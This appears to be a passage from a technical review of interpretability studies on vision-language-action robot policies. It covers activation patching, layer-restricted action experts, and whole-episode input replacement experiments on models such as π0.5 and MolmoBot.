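- S is the *identity* of the object that the instruction names.
- G = V(S) is the *target location*, found by looking up the named object in the layout.

The arm then goes to G. To find out which of these variables an internal state contains, Swann and colleagues copied the state from a donor run into the original run, where the apple is on the left and the instruction names it. They used three kinds of donor:

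- In comparison A, the layout and the instruction both change. The donor run has the banana on the left and an instruction to pick up the banana, so the target location is still the left.
- In comparison B, only the instruction changes. The donor run has the original layout and an instruction to pick up the banana, which is on the right.
- In comparison C, only the layout changes. The donor run has an instruction to pick up the apple, which is now on the right.

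### What each hypothesis predicts

In the original run, the arm goes left. The table shows where it should go after a patch, depending on what the patched state contains:

| The patched state contains | A: both change | B: instruction changes | C: layout changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Right | Left | Right |
| Identity | Right | Right | Left |
| Target location | Left | Right | Right |
| None of these | Left | Left | Left |

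In comparison A, the predicted effect of the patch depends on what the state contains. If it contains the layout, the patched state represents the apple as being on the right. The instruction still names the apple, so the arm goes right. If it contains the identity of the requested object, the patch changes that object to the banana, which is still on the right in the picture, so the arm again goes right. If it contains the target location, the patch replaces "left" with "left" and nothing changes.

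No single comparison can separate the three hypotheses, because the arm can move to only two places. If the arm moves right in A, the state could contain the layout or the identity. In B, the state could contain the identity or the target location, and in C, the layout or the target location. But each hypothesis predicts a different pattern across the three comparisons.

Two comparisons would be enough if every state contained at most one of the variables, since the four rows already differ in columns A and B. The third comparison provides a check. Every row has either two moves to the right or none, so a state that redirected the arm in only one comparison, or in all three, would contradict the scheme.

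However, the scheme can't distinguish a patch that transfers the target location from one that transfers both the layout and the identity. Layout and identity together give the model enough information to repeat what it did in the donor run, so the arm goes left in A and right in B and C in either case. Patching smaller groups of tokens can help to tell the two cases apart.

### Scoring a change of direction

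To measure how far a patch redirects the arm, Swann and colleagues used the trajectory-shift score

E = ⟨patched − original, reference − original⟩ / ‖reference − original‖²

Each term is a predicted path. The reference is the arm's path in the original scene when the instruction names the other object, so here it is always the reach towards the banana on the right. A score of 0 means the patch moved the arm no closer to the reference path, and a score of 1 means it fully redirected the arm to that path.

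An ordinary recovery score would not work in comparison A because the arm moves left in both the original and donor runs, so the score would divide by a difference close to zero. E avoids this because its reference doesn't depend on the donor.

Here is an example with invented numbers for a single moment. The robot's hand has moved 2 cm to the left in the original run and 2 cm to the right in the reference run. In the patched run, it has moved 1 cm to the right and 1 cm up. Compared with the original run, the patch has shifted the hand 3 cm to the right and 1 cm up, while the reference is 4 cm to the right. The score is

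E = (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 4² = 12 / 16 = 0.75

The upward movement adds nothing to the score. To check that they hadn't missed such effects at the action expert's inputs, Swann and colleagues also measured the distance between the patched and original paths in all directions, and the same connections stood out.

An average score can still be ambiguous. If E averages 0.5, half of the patches may have redirected the arm completely, or all of them may have sent it to a point between the two objects. Only the first case would fit a causal model in which the arm goes to one object or the other. Pîslar and colleagues measure the share of patches for which the network and the causal model give the same output, which would help distinguish the two cases.

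### Thirteen pairs of objects

Swann and colleagues recorded 13 pairs of household objects on a real robot's table, with each pair in both layouts. Each of the 26 scenes had two instructions, giving 52 inputs. The four inputs for each pair of objects can be matched in six ways, two for each of the three comparisons, so each comparison has 26 matched pairs of inputs. Patching in both directions gives 52 ordered pairs per comparison, or 156 in total.

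They repeated every patch with eight sets of random starting numbers, so each average in the backbone experiments covers 416 patches. In total, they ran over 775,000 patches on the three models.

### Layout, identity and location in the backbone

In the early layers, the image tokens contained the layout. Patching them redirected the arm in comparisons A and C, with E close to 1 for the more influential camera. This was the wrist camera in π0.5 and MolmoBot, and the camera overlooking the table in MolmoAct2.

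In comparison B, patching the image tokens of MolmoBot and MolmoAct2 necessarily had no effect, because the image comes before the instruction in these models. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) reports the same result for question-answering models when only the question changes.

In the early layers, the state at the instruction's noun contained the object's identity, and patching it redirected the arm in comparisons A and B. The result in A is more informative because the "banana" state came from a run with the banana on the left, but patching it in moved the arm to the right, where the banana was in the original scene. If the state had contained the donor's target location, the patch would not have redirected the arm.

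In later layers, the text tokens contained the target location. The clearest evidence comes from comparison C, where both runs use the same instruction, so any difference between the text tokens' states must come from the images. Patching these states redirected the arm. In comparison A, where the target location doesn't change, patching them had little effect. Earlier image-swap experiments on question-answering models had also found that information about spatial relations moves to the question's tokens.

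The location didn't have to be in the noun or in words about space. Swann and colleagues searched MolmoAct2's prompt for small sets of text tokens that kept at least 75% of the effect of patching all 79 (they left out the tokens for the robot's joint positions). At layer 18, four tokens kept 89% of the effect:

- the noun
- the full stop after the task
- the "The" that begins the next sentence
- the "the" in "the current state of the robot"

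At layers 19 to 21, the search needed 10 or 11 tokens to keep 76% to 77%. By layer 22, a marker at the end of the prompt had become important. That marker and four tokens around the boundary between the sentences together kept 77%.

These sets worked about as well with random starting numbers that Swann and colleagues hadn't used in the search, keeping 72% to 90% of the effect. But the search used all 13 pairs of objects, so these results don't show whether the same tokens would matter for new objects.

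π0.5 was different because its image tokens can read the instruction. In the middle layers, patching them redirected the arm in comparison B even though the pictures were identical. They also had an effect in comparison C, while their effect in comparison A declined with depth. This is the pattern for target location, so in π0.5 both image and text tokens can contain it.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) provides independent evidence from MolmoBot using linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a quantity from internal states. At layer 21, a probe predicted the target object's 3D position with an R² of 0.75 (1 would be perfect) in houses it had not been fitted on. The typical error along each axis was smaller than the width of the gripper.

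As the study points out, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, so probing can't replace patching. But the probe also showed that as the object moved across the surface, the internal states traced a path of nearly the same shape. This suggests that the backbone represents position as a continuous quantity and not just as "left" or "right", which a test with only two locations couldn't show.

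### What reaches the action expert

Patching a state in the backbone affects all the later layers. To find out which connections to the action expert matter, Swann and colleagues left the backbone's computation unchanged. They replaced only the information passed through one connection, or through three neighbouring ones, with that from the donor run.

In comparisons B and C, the effects were concentrated in one to three connections in the middle-to-late layers. Swann and colleagues call this band the *action-conditioning interface*. In comparison A, no single connection or group of three shifted the reach by more than 0.022 in any of the models, as the target-location hypothesis predicts.

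These patches replaced the states of all the tokens at a connection, so they can't show whether the backbone combines the layout and the identity or passes them on separately for the action expert to combine. To test this, Swann and colleagues returned to the backbone and patched only the image tokens, only the noun or only the text at the same layers. In comparison A, none of these patches shifted the reach by more than 0.05. At the same layers, the effects in comparisons B and C were 0.42 to 0.88.

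This result rules out only one version of the alternative, though they conclude that it rules out the alternative as a whole. If the image tokens had contained the layout and the text tokens the identity, patching either group alone would have redirected the arm in comparison A. But the text tokens might contain both the layout and the identity, and patching all the text would then transfer both. Patching only part of each token's state could separate the two variables. Pîslar and colleagues describe a way to do this by searching for directions within a state that correspond to a variable in the causal model.

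Although the effect was concentrated in a few connections, the others also had some influence together. When Swann and colleagues patched every connection except the strongest one or the strongest three, the effect was much smaller than when they patched everything, but still appreciable.

### Removing the other connections

If a few connections provide enough information to the action expert, the policy should work about as well without the others. Swann and colleagues tested this with MolmoBot on 3,000 simulated episodes in houses that were not in the training data. The episodes were split equally among three tasks: picking up an object, placing it in or on something, and placing it next to another object.

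| Backbone layers the action expert reads | Training | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Full training | 46.9% |
| 23 to 25 | Full training | 46.7% |
| 24 only | Adapted from the finished model | 44.5% |
| 12 only | Adapted from the finished model | 17.8% |

Keeping 3 of the 36 connections barely changed the success rate and reduced the estimated computation by 33%. With 3,000 episodes per policy, a true drop in success rate of more than about 3 percentage points would be unlikely for these two trained models.

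The policy that reads only layer 12 succeeded in 17.8% of episodes, and the policy that reads only layer 24 succeeded in 44.5%. Both started from the finished MolmoBot and had 50,000 further training steps, so the comparison is fair. The gap of almost 27 percentage points is good evidence that the choice of layer matters. Comparing the 17.8% directly with the 46.7% for the policy that reads layers 23 to 25 would be misleading, because that policy had full training.

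Layer 12 is a fairly weak baseline, though, because it is only a third of the way through the backbone, well before the connections that patching identified. A policy that reads only layer 20 or layer 28 would be a harder test of whether patching had found the best place.

Retraining also limits what the 46.7% shows about the original model. A policy trained with only three connections can learn to send everything through them. Its success shows that these layers can supply enough information, but the original model may also have used other connections. Similarly, research on editing facts found that an edit can succeed in a layer that tracing didn't identify.

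About half of the reduction in computation comes from the action expert, which has fewer connections to process. The rest comes from stopping the backbone after layer 25, because nothing uses the output of later layers. The time to produce an action chunk fell from 311 to 209 milliseconds.

Some of this saving depends on MolmoBot's code, which reprocesses the backbone's states in each of the action expert's ten steps. Storing the results would reduce computation more with 36 connections than with 3, so it would narrow the gap between them. In π0.5, the action expert already reuses keys and values from the backbone, and restricting it to layers 14 to 16 reduced the estimated computation by only 5%.

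Swann and colleagues tried the restricted π0.5 on a real robot, with tasks such as putting fruit in a basket and stacking bowls. It succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 of 100 for a version with all its connections. With so few trials, the restriction could still lower the true success rate by about 10 percentage points. The restricted version also finished its successful trials faster, with a median time of 26.5 seconds instead of 34.9, averaged over the tasks. Swann and colleagues suggest that reading fewer layers may have reduced overfitting, but they didn't test this.

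### When the instruction supplies a location by itself

The causal model assumes that the arm goes to wherever the named object is. A policy might instead have learned where that object usually was in its training data. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six policies for such shortcuts in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. In the tasks it used, each object the robot had to fetch was always in the same place during training, so a policy could predict the object's location from its name alone.

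Zhang and colleagues first changed only the layout, swapping the positions of the requested object and another one. Most policies sent the arm to the requested object's old position. They may have been following the familiar scene or using a location they had learned to associate with the instruction. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers kept a scene the same but asked for a different object in it, one that had stood elsewhere during its own training task. A policy that follows the scene should go to the target position from the scene's original task. A policy that relies on the instruction alone should go to where the newly named object stood in training, and a policy that uses both inputs should go to the object itself.

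The table shows where the gripper first closed:

| Policy | Layout changed: old place | Layout changed: requested object | Instruction changed: place of the original task | Instruction changed: named object's training place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 0% | 84% | 15% |
| π0-FAST | 100% | 0% | 2% | 96% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
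| π0.5 | 61% | 21% | 18% | 79% |

The first three policies mainly followed the scene, and the other three mainly followed a location implied by the instruction. After the instruction changed, only π0.5 reached the newly named object, in 2 of 200 episodes. The first test alone would have made five of the policies look the same.

In comparison B, a remembered location could also be mistaken for a target location, because changing "apple" to "banana" would redirect the arm even if the policy ignored the picture. Comparison C guards against this because the instruction stays the same, and so would a remembered location. When Swann and colleagues patched π0.5's later text tokens in comparison C, the patch redirected the arm, so the location in those tokens depended on the picture. This result may differ from the LIBERO one because this version of the model was trained on more varied scenes.

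Zhang and colleagues also blocked attention inside π0.5 after moving the requested object. In two of the five tasks, the object's new location was familiar from other tasks, so they didn't count reaches to it, which might not depend on the image. By this stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. The count fell to 0 when the image tokens could not attend to the instruction, and rose to 64 when the action expert could not attend to the instruction directly.

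The information passing through the image tokens therefore helped the arm find the object, while the direct route from the instruction pulled it towards the old place. This fits the finding that π0.5's image tokens can contain the target location. With the objects in their usual places, 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded when the direct route was blocked. Both routes pointed to the same location in those scenes, so a test in familiar scenes would have missed the conflict.

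Strengthening the effect that passed through the image tokens and removing the direct effect raised the success rate on moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%. The model's weights stayed the same, so this is a stronger check on the two routes than pruning followed by retraining.

### One moment and two places

Swann and colleagues patched only the first time step of each episode, when the robot is in the same position in both runs and both objects are in view of both cameras. Once the arm starts moving towards a different object in each run, the joint readings and wrist camera views no longer match. The experiments may therefore have missed computation that matters later, such as the final adjustments before a grasp.

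They reply that the restricted policies completed whole tasks, including grasping and stacking, even though the connections were chosen using only the first time step. This shows that the chosen layers can support the later stages. But the policies had been retrained, so they may have learned to send information about grasping through connections that the original model used for other things.

The causal model also covers only the choice between two places. A state that redirects the arm might contain a set of coordinates or a plan for a particular movement that ends at those coordinates, and the causal model makes the same prediction in both cases. Moving one object through many positions and patching between them would show whether the reach follows in small steps. Patching between two different routes to the same position could then help distinguish a plan from a location.

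The patching results also don't prove that a variable is stored only where it was found. Patching four tokens at layer 18 of MolmoAct2 was enough to transfer most of the location, but other tokens may contain copies that the model would use if the location were missing from those four. Testing this would require removing the location from the four tokens and checking whether the arm still reached the right object.

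Studying later stages of a task requires interventions that continue as the robot moves. For example, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced internal states throughout whole episodes in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*.

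## Replacing a robot's inputs for a whole episode

A robot policy runs many times in one episode, and each action moves the arm, which changes the next camera image and joint readings. This cycle is called a *closed loop*. If an experimenter alters an input at every step, the effect of that input mixes with the consequences of earlier actions. Swann and colleagues avoided this by patching only the first step.

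### A two-step example

Suppose a gripper starts at 0 cm on a rail and an object lies at 8 cm. The policy takes the object's position from the camera and the gripper's position from the joint readings, and at each step it moves the gripper half of the remaining distance. The gripper moves 4 cm and then 2 cm. An experimenter then reruns the episode from 0 cm, replacing every image with one that shows the object at 4 cm. This time the gripper moves 2 cm and then 1 cm.

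The second movement has shrunk by 1 cm, but it also started from a different place. The table shows how far the policy would move in each combination:

| Gripper's position before the second step | Original image | Replaced image |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 2 cm | 0 cm |
| 2 cm | 3 cm | 1 cm |

From either position, replacing the image shortens the movement by 2 cm. Starting 2 cm further back lengthens it by 1 cm, which hides half of the image's effect. The two changes add up because this policy is linear. In a real policy, the image's effect would probably depend on the starting position, and errors could grow from step to step instead of partly cancelling.

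Researchers can isolate the input's effect by computing the altered action at a recorded state without carrying it out. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) did this for a walking robot, testing six replacements at each of 252 recorded states. In separate episodes, the same paper erased the controller's memory before every step and let the robot continue. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, measured the influence of image regions along recorded expert movements to keep errors from compounding. Tests at recorded states can't show whether the robot would recover from a bad action and finish the task, so researchers also need to run whole episodes.

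### DeRail's three replacements

*DERAIL* (2026) tested five policies on the 40 simulated tasks in LIBERO, which form four suites of ten. Two of the policies, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, are *world-action models*, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. Each policy attempted each task from 50 starting states, or 2,000 episodes per condition.

In the first condition, a uniform greyish brown replaced every camera image. In the second, the instruction was always "remain still." In the third, the readings of the gripper's position, orientation and opening stayed at their first values while the robot moved normally. An episode counted as a success only if the robot completed the original task.

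| Policy | Normal inputs | Constant image | "remain still." | Frozen readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 0.0% | 60.3% | 41.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 1.7% | 19.3% | 7.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 1.9% | 55.6% | No separate input |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 0.0% | 46.0% | 86.6% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 0.1% | 58.7% | No separate input |

The figures for normal inputs come from earlier publications and released models, not from new runs. On three of the four suites, the LingBot-VA versions tested were trained by other people, so replacing the inputs may not explain all of the model's losses in performance.

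The few successes without a picture were mostly accidents. π0.5 succeeded in 37 of 500 episodes (7.4%) in the Goal suite. It kept moving towards the stove while turning its gripper, and sometimes hit the knob, which completed the task "turn on the stove". If all 37 successes came from that task, π0.5 completed it in 74% of attempts without a picture. A high success rate on a single task can therefore be misleading.

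The results for "remain still." depended heavily on the suite:

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 58.4% | 96.2% | 9.2% | 77.4% |
| π0 | 26.2% | 30.2% | 1.6% | 19.0% |
| π0.5 | 67.4% | 66.6% | 12.8% | 75.6% |
| Fast-WAM | 40.0% | 86.6% | 4.2% | 53.2% |
| LingBot-VA | 82.6% | 58.0% | 9.8% | 84.2% |

All ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. A policy that always performed the same task would succeed about 10% of the time. In the other suites, the scene is often enough to identify the task. The success rates also understate how often the robots kept working, because some carried out a task other than the original.

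### Vision or memorized trajectories?

Success under the instruction "remain still" shows that a policy can choose and perform a task without the right instruction. It might be responding to the scene or repeating a movement it memorized in training. Failure with the constant image is evidence against completely blind repetition, because LIBERO's objects hardly move between episodes, so a policy with one memorized path per task could have succeeded from the instruction alone. But the unfamiliar image might have disrupted a memorized path.

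*DERAIL* suggests a combination of the two, in which seeing the gripper near an object prompts the movement that usually followed in training. The experimenters let OpenVLA-OFT begin reaching for a bowl, then changed the instruction to "remain still." The model lifted the bowl from all 20 starting configurations. When they masked everything except the robot and the bowl, it still lifted the bowl in 17 cases, so the view of the gripper and the bowl was enough in most cases. It never lifted the bowl when they froze both cameras at their first images, although those images also contradicted the joint readings.

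Grant and colleagues argue that policies store movements tied to fixed coordinates. They recorded a policy's internal states during one task and copied them at every step into an episode with a different scene and instruction. By their measure, π0.5's movements resembled the recorded task more than the current one 99.6% of the time. They overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at every action position, and those states almost completely determine the movement, which makes the result less surprising.

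Their test on a real robot has the same problem. After they moved the donor task's object 10 to 15 cm, copying the recorded states sent the arm to the object's old position in all 50 trials. Without copied states, the arm went to the new position. The recorded states evidently contained a location, but the policy may have computed it from the camera images during the donor run. The LIBERO experiments that moved an object without changing the policy's internal states are better evidence of memorized locations, because most policies still sent the arm to the object's old position.

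### Do robot policies ignore instructions?

When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 episodes. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96% of the time in the Object suite, but only 12% of the time in the Goal suite. π0.5 succeeded 31.6% and 5.8% of the time, respectively. Grant and colleagues conclude that vision dominates and that language matters when the scene leaves the task unclear.

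Some of their evidence for visual dominance is weaker. In one experiment, π0.5 completed 6% of Goal episodes when given an empty instruction. Copying in the backbone's states from a normal episode raised this to 80%, which they attribute to the visual pathway. But the backbone processes words as well as images, and the normal episode had the correct instruction, so the copied states could have supplied the missing instruction.

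An instruction for a different task that is possible in the same scene is a better test than an empty or negative instruction. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. In the Object suite, four policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of episodes and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On a real robot, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials, and another policy, GR00T N1.7, did so in 94.2%.

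The same policies can follow instructions well when the scene doesn't reveal the task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) also replaced the original instructions with ones for other valid tasks. In the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 each completed the newly requested task in 97% of episodes. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT did so in at most 1%, and π0.5 in 28%. The Object results therefore don't show that robot policies ignore instructions in general.

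A policy doesn't necessarily learn to ignore an instruction just because the picture already identifies the task. The experimenters tested this by fine-tuning a policy on Goal tasks with a coloured square in every image, using a different colour for each task. The policy could have learned to follow the square, but it still obeyed conflicting instructions in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. The experimenters suggest that the model could already turn instructions into actions, so it never needed to learn the new cue.

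The model still retains information about the instruction. *DERAIL* gave π0.5 four different instructions at the same moment of an episode and measured how much its internal states differed. Once the gripper had moved close to a bottle, the differences at the output of the backbone were still 95% as large as earlier in the reach, but those in the action expert's final step were only 19% as large. This detailed comparison covers two moments of one trajectory, though a second trajectory showed a similar pattern.

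### With and without joint readings

Freezing the joint readings hurt π0 badly but had a much smaller effect on Fast-WAM. This doesn't show whether π0 could have learned the tasks without the readings. Testing that requires training separate policies with and without them.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, did this with versions of π0.5 on 45 simulated kitchen tasks. Proprioceptive state is the robot's readings of its own position, which here included the position of its mobile base. Without these readings, the policy succeeded in 54.6% of episodes. Five ways of adding the current reading gave success rates of 55.7% to 57.7%. Only the best one, writing the readings into the prompt as text, was clearly better than having no readings.

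The best place to add the readings depended on how many there were. On 20 longer tasks, the success rate without readings was 28.4%:

| Where the readings enter | Current reading only | Last eight readings |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone, after the image and instruction tokens | 34.4% | 33.8% |
| Action expert, before the action tokens | 28.2% | 39.0% |

Filling all eight places in the action expert with copies of the current reading gave only 30.8%, so most of the benefit came from information about how the robot had been moving. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance differences in training could account for some of the gaps.

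Where the readings enter a model also determines what replacing them can disturb. Zhao and colleagues ran trained policies on the same images with and without the readings. Readings that entered through the backbone changed how the instruction tokens attended to the image, while those that entered through the action expert left the backbone's processing unchanged. Freezing the readings could therefore interfere with the use of the image in one model but not in another.

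Joint readings can also act as a backup when a camera fails. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, trained policies with and without the readings, then interrupted one camera at a time. With both cameras working, π0.5 succeeded in 95.3% of episodes with readings and 94.7% without, so this test alone would have made the readings look almost useless. When the wrist camera went black, the success rates fell to 21.3% with readings and 0% without.

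### What a fall in success means

A constant image removes visual information, but it also differs from anything in the policy's training data, as blank images do in question answering. The policies' performance in *DERAIL* collapsed with that image, but the result doesn't show how much of the failure came from missing information and how much from the unfamiliar input.

Using a real image doesn't solve this if the image stays the same, because it matches the robot's surroundings less and less as the episode goes on. When Suh and colleagues blacked out the camera overlooking the scene, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of episodes and GR00T in 51.6%. When they froze it at its first image, success was between 5.8% and 9.3%. Freezing the wrist camera left the movement commands almost normal for the first 20 steps, but by steps 50 to 79 their directions were unrelated to those of the normal commands.

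Frozen joint readings have the same problem. They are correct at first, then conflict more and more with the images, so a failure may come from the conflict rather than the lack of new readings. But the harm doesn't always grow with the length of the task. For reasons that are unclear, OpenVLA-OFT with frozen readings still succeeded in 93.4% of episodes in the Long suite, but in only 7.2% in the Spatial suite.

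A robot that obeys the instruction "remain still." will fail the original task. π0's success rate of 1.6% in the Goal suite could therefore mean that it stayed still, did something else or tried the task and failed. Telling these apart requires looking at how the robot moved. The instruction was also unfamiliar, so *DERAIL* fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on 100 examples of staying still and then gave the instruction partway through other tasks. Even so, the gripper travelled 7.9 cm on average over the next 20 steps. The earliest switch came after five steps, so the test doesn't show whether the robot would have stayed still if told to at the start.

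### Realistic donors that last

The instruction is the easiest input to replace realistically. An experimenter can request another task that is possible in the same scene, keep that instruction for the whole episode, and record which task the robot completes. The main difficulty is that the robot may make the new task impossible, for example by knocking over an object needed for the task.

A realistic donor for the cameras would show the same scene with the target object somewhere else. A recording from another episode would soon fail, because the recorded arm and the real arm would move differently. A simulator could instead show the real arm's current position at every step and draw the object in a false place, while leaving the physical object where it is. Suh and colleagues did something similar when they hid selected objects from one camera without changing the physics. But the images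 no longer match the physics at contact, when the gripper closes on an object that isn't there or hits one that the camera doesn't show.

The donor for the joint readings could be the real values plus a constant error, such as 3 cm to the left. Unlike frozen readings, these would keep changing as the arm moved. But they still wouldn't match the camera images, so the experimenter would have to alter the images too, and the test would no longer change just one input.

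The replacement must also cover every copy of the input that the model keeps. *CoTacWAM* (2026), which studies robots with cameras and touch sensors, removes an input from stored history and reference images as well as from current observations. *DERAIL* kept LingBot-VA's normal history mechanism and changed only the external inputs. The history includes the robot's past actions, so the model could still have inferred some of the arm's movement after the camera images turned brown.
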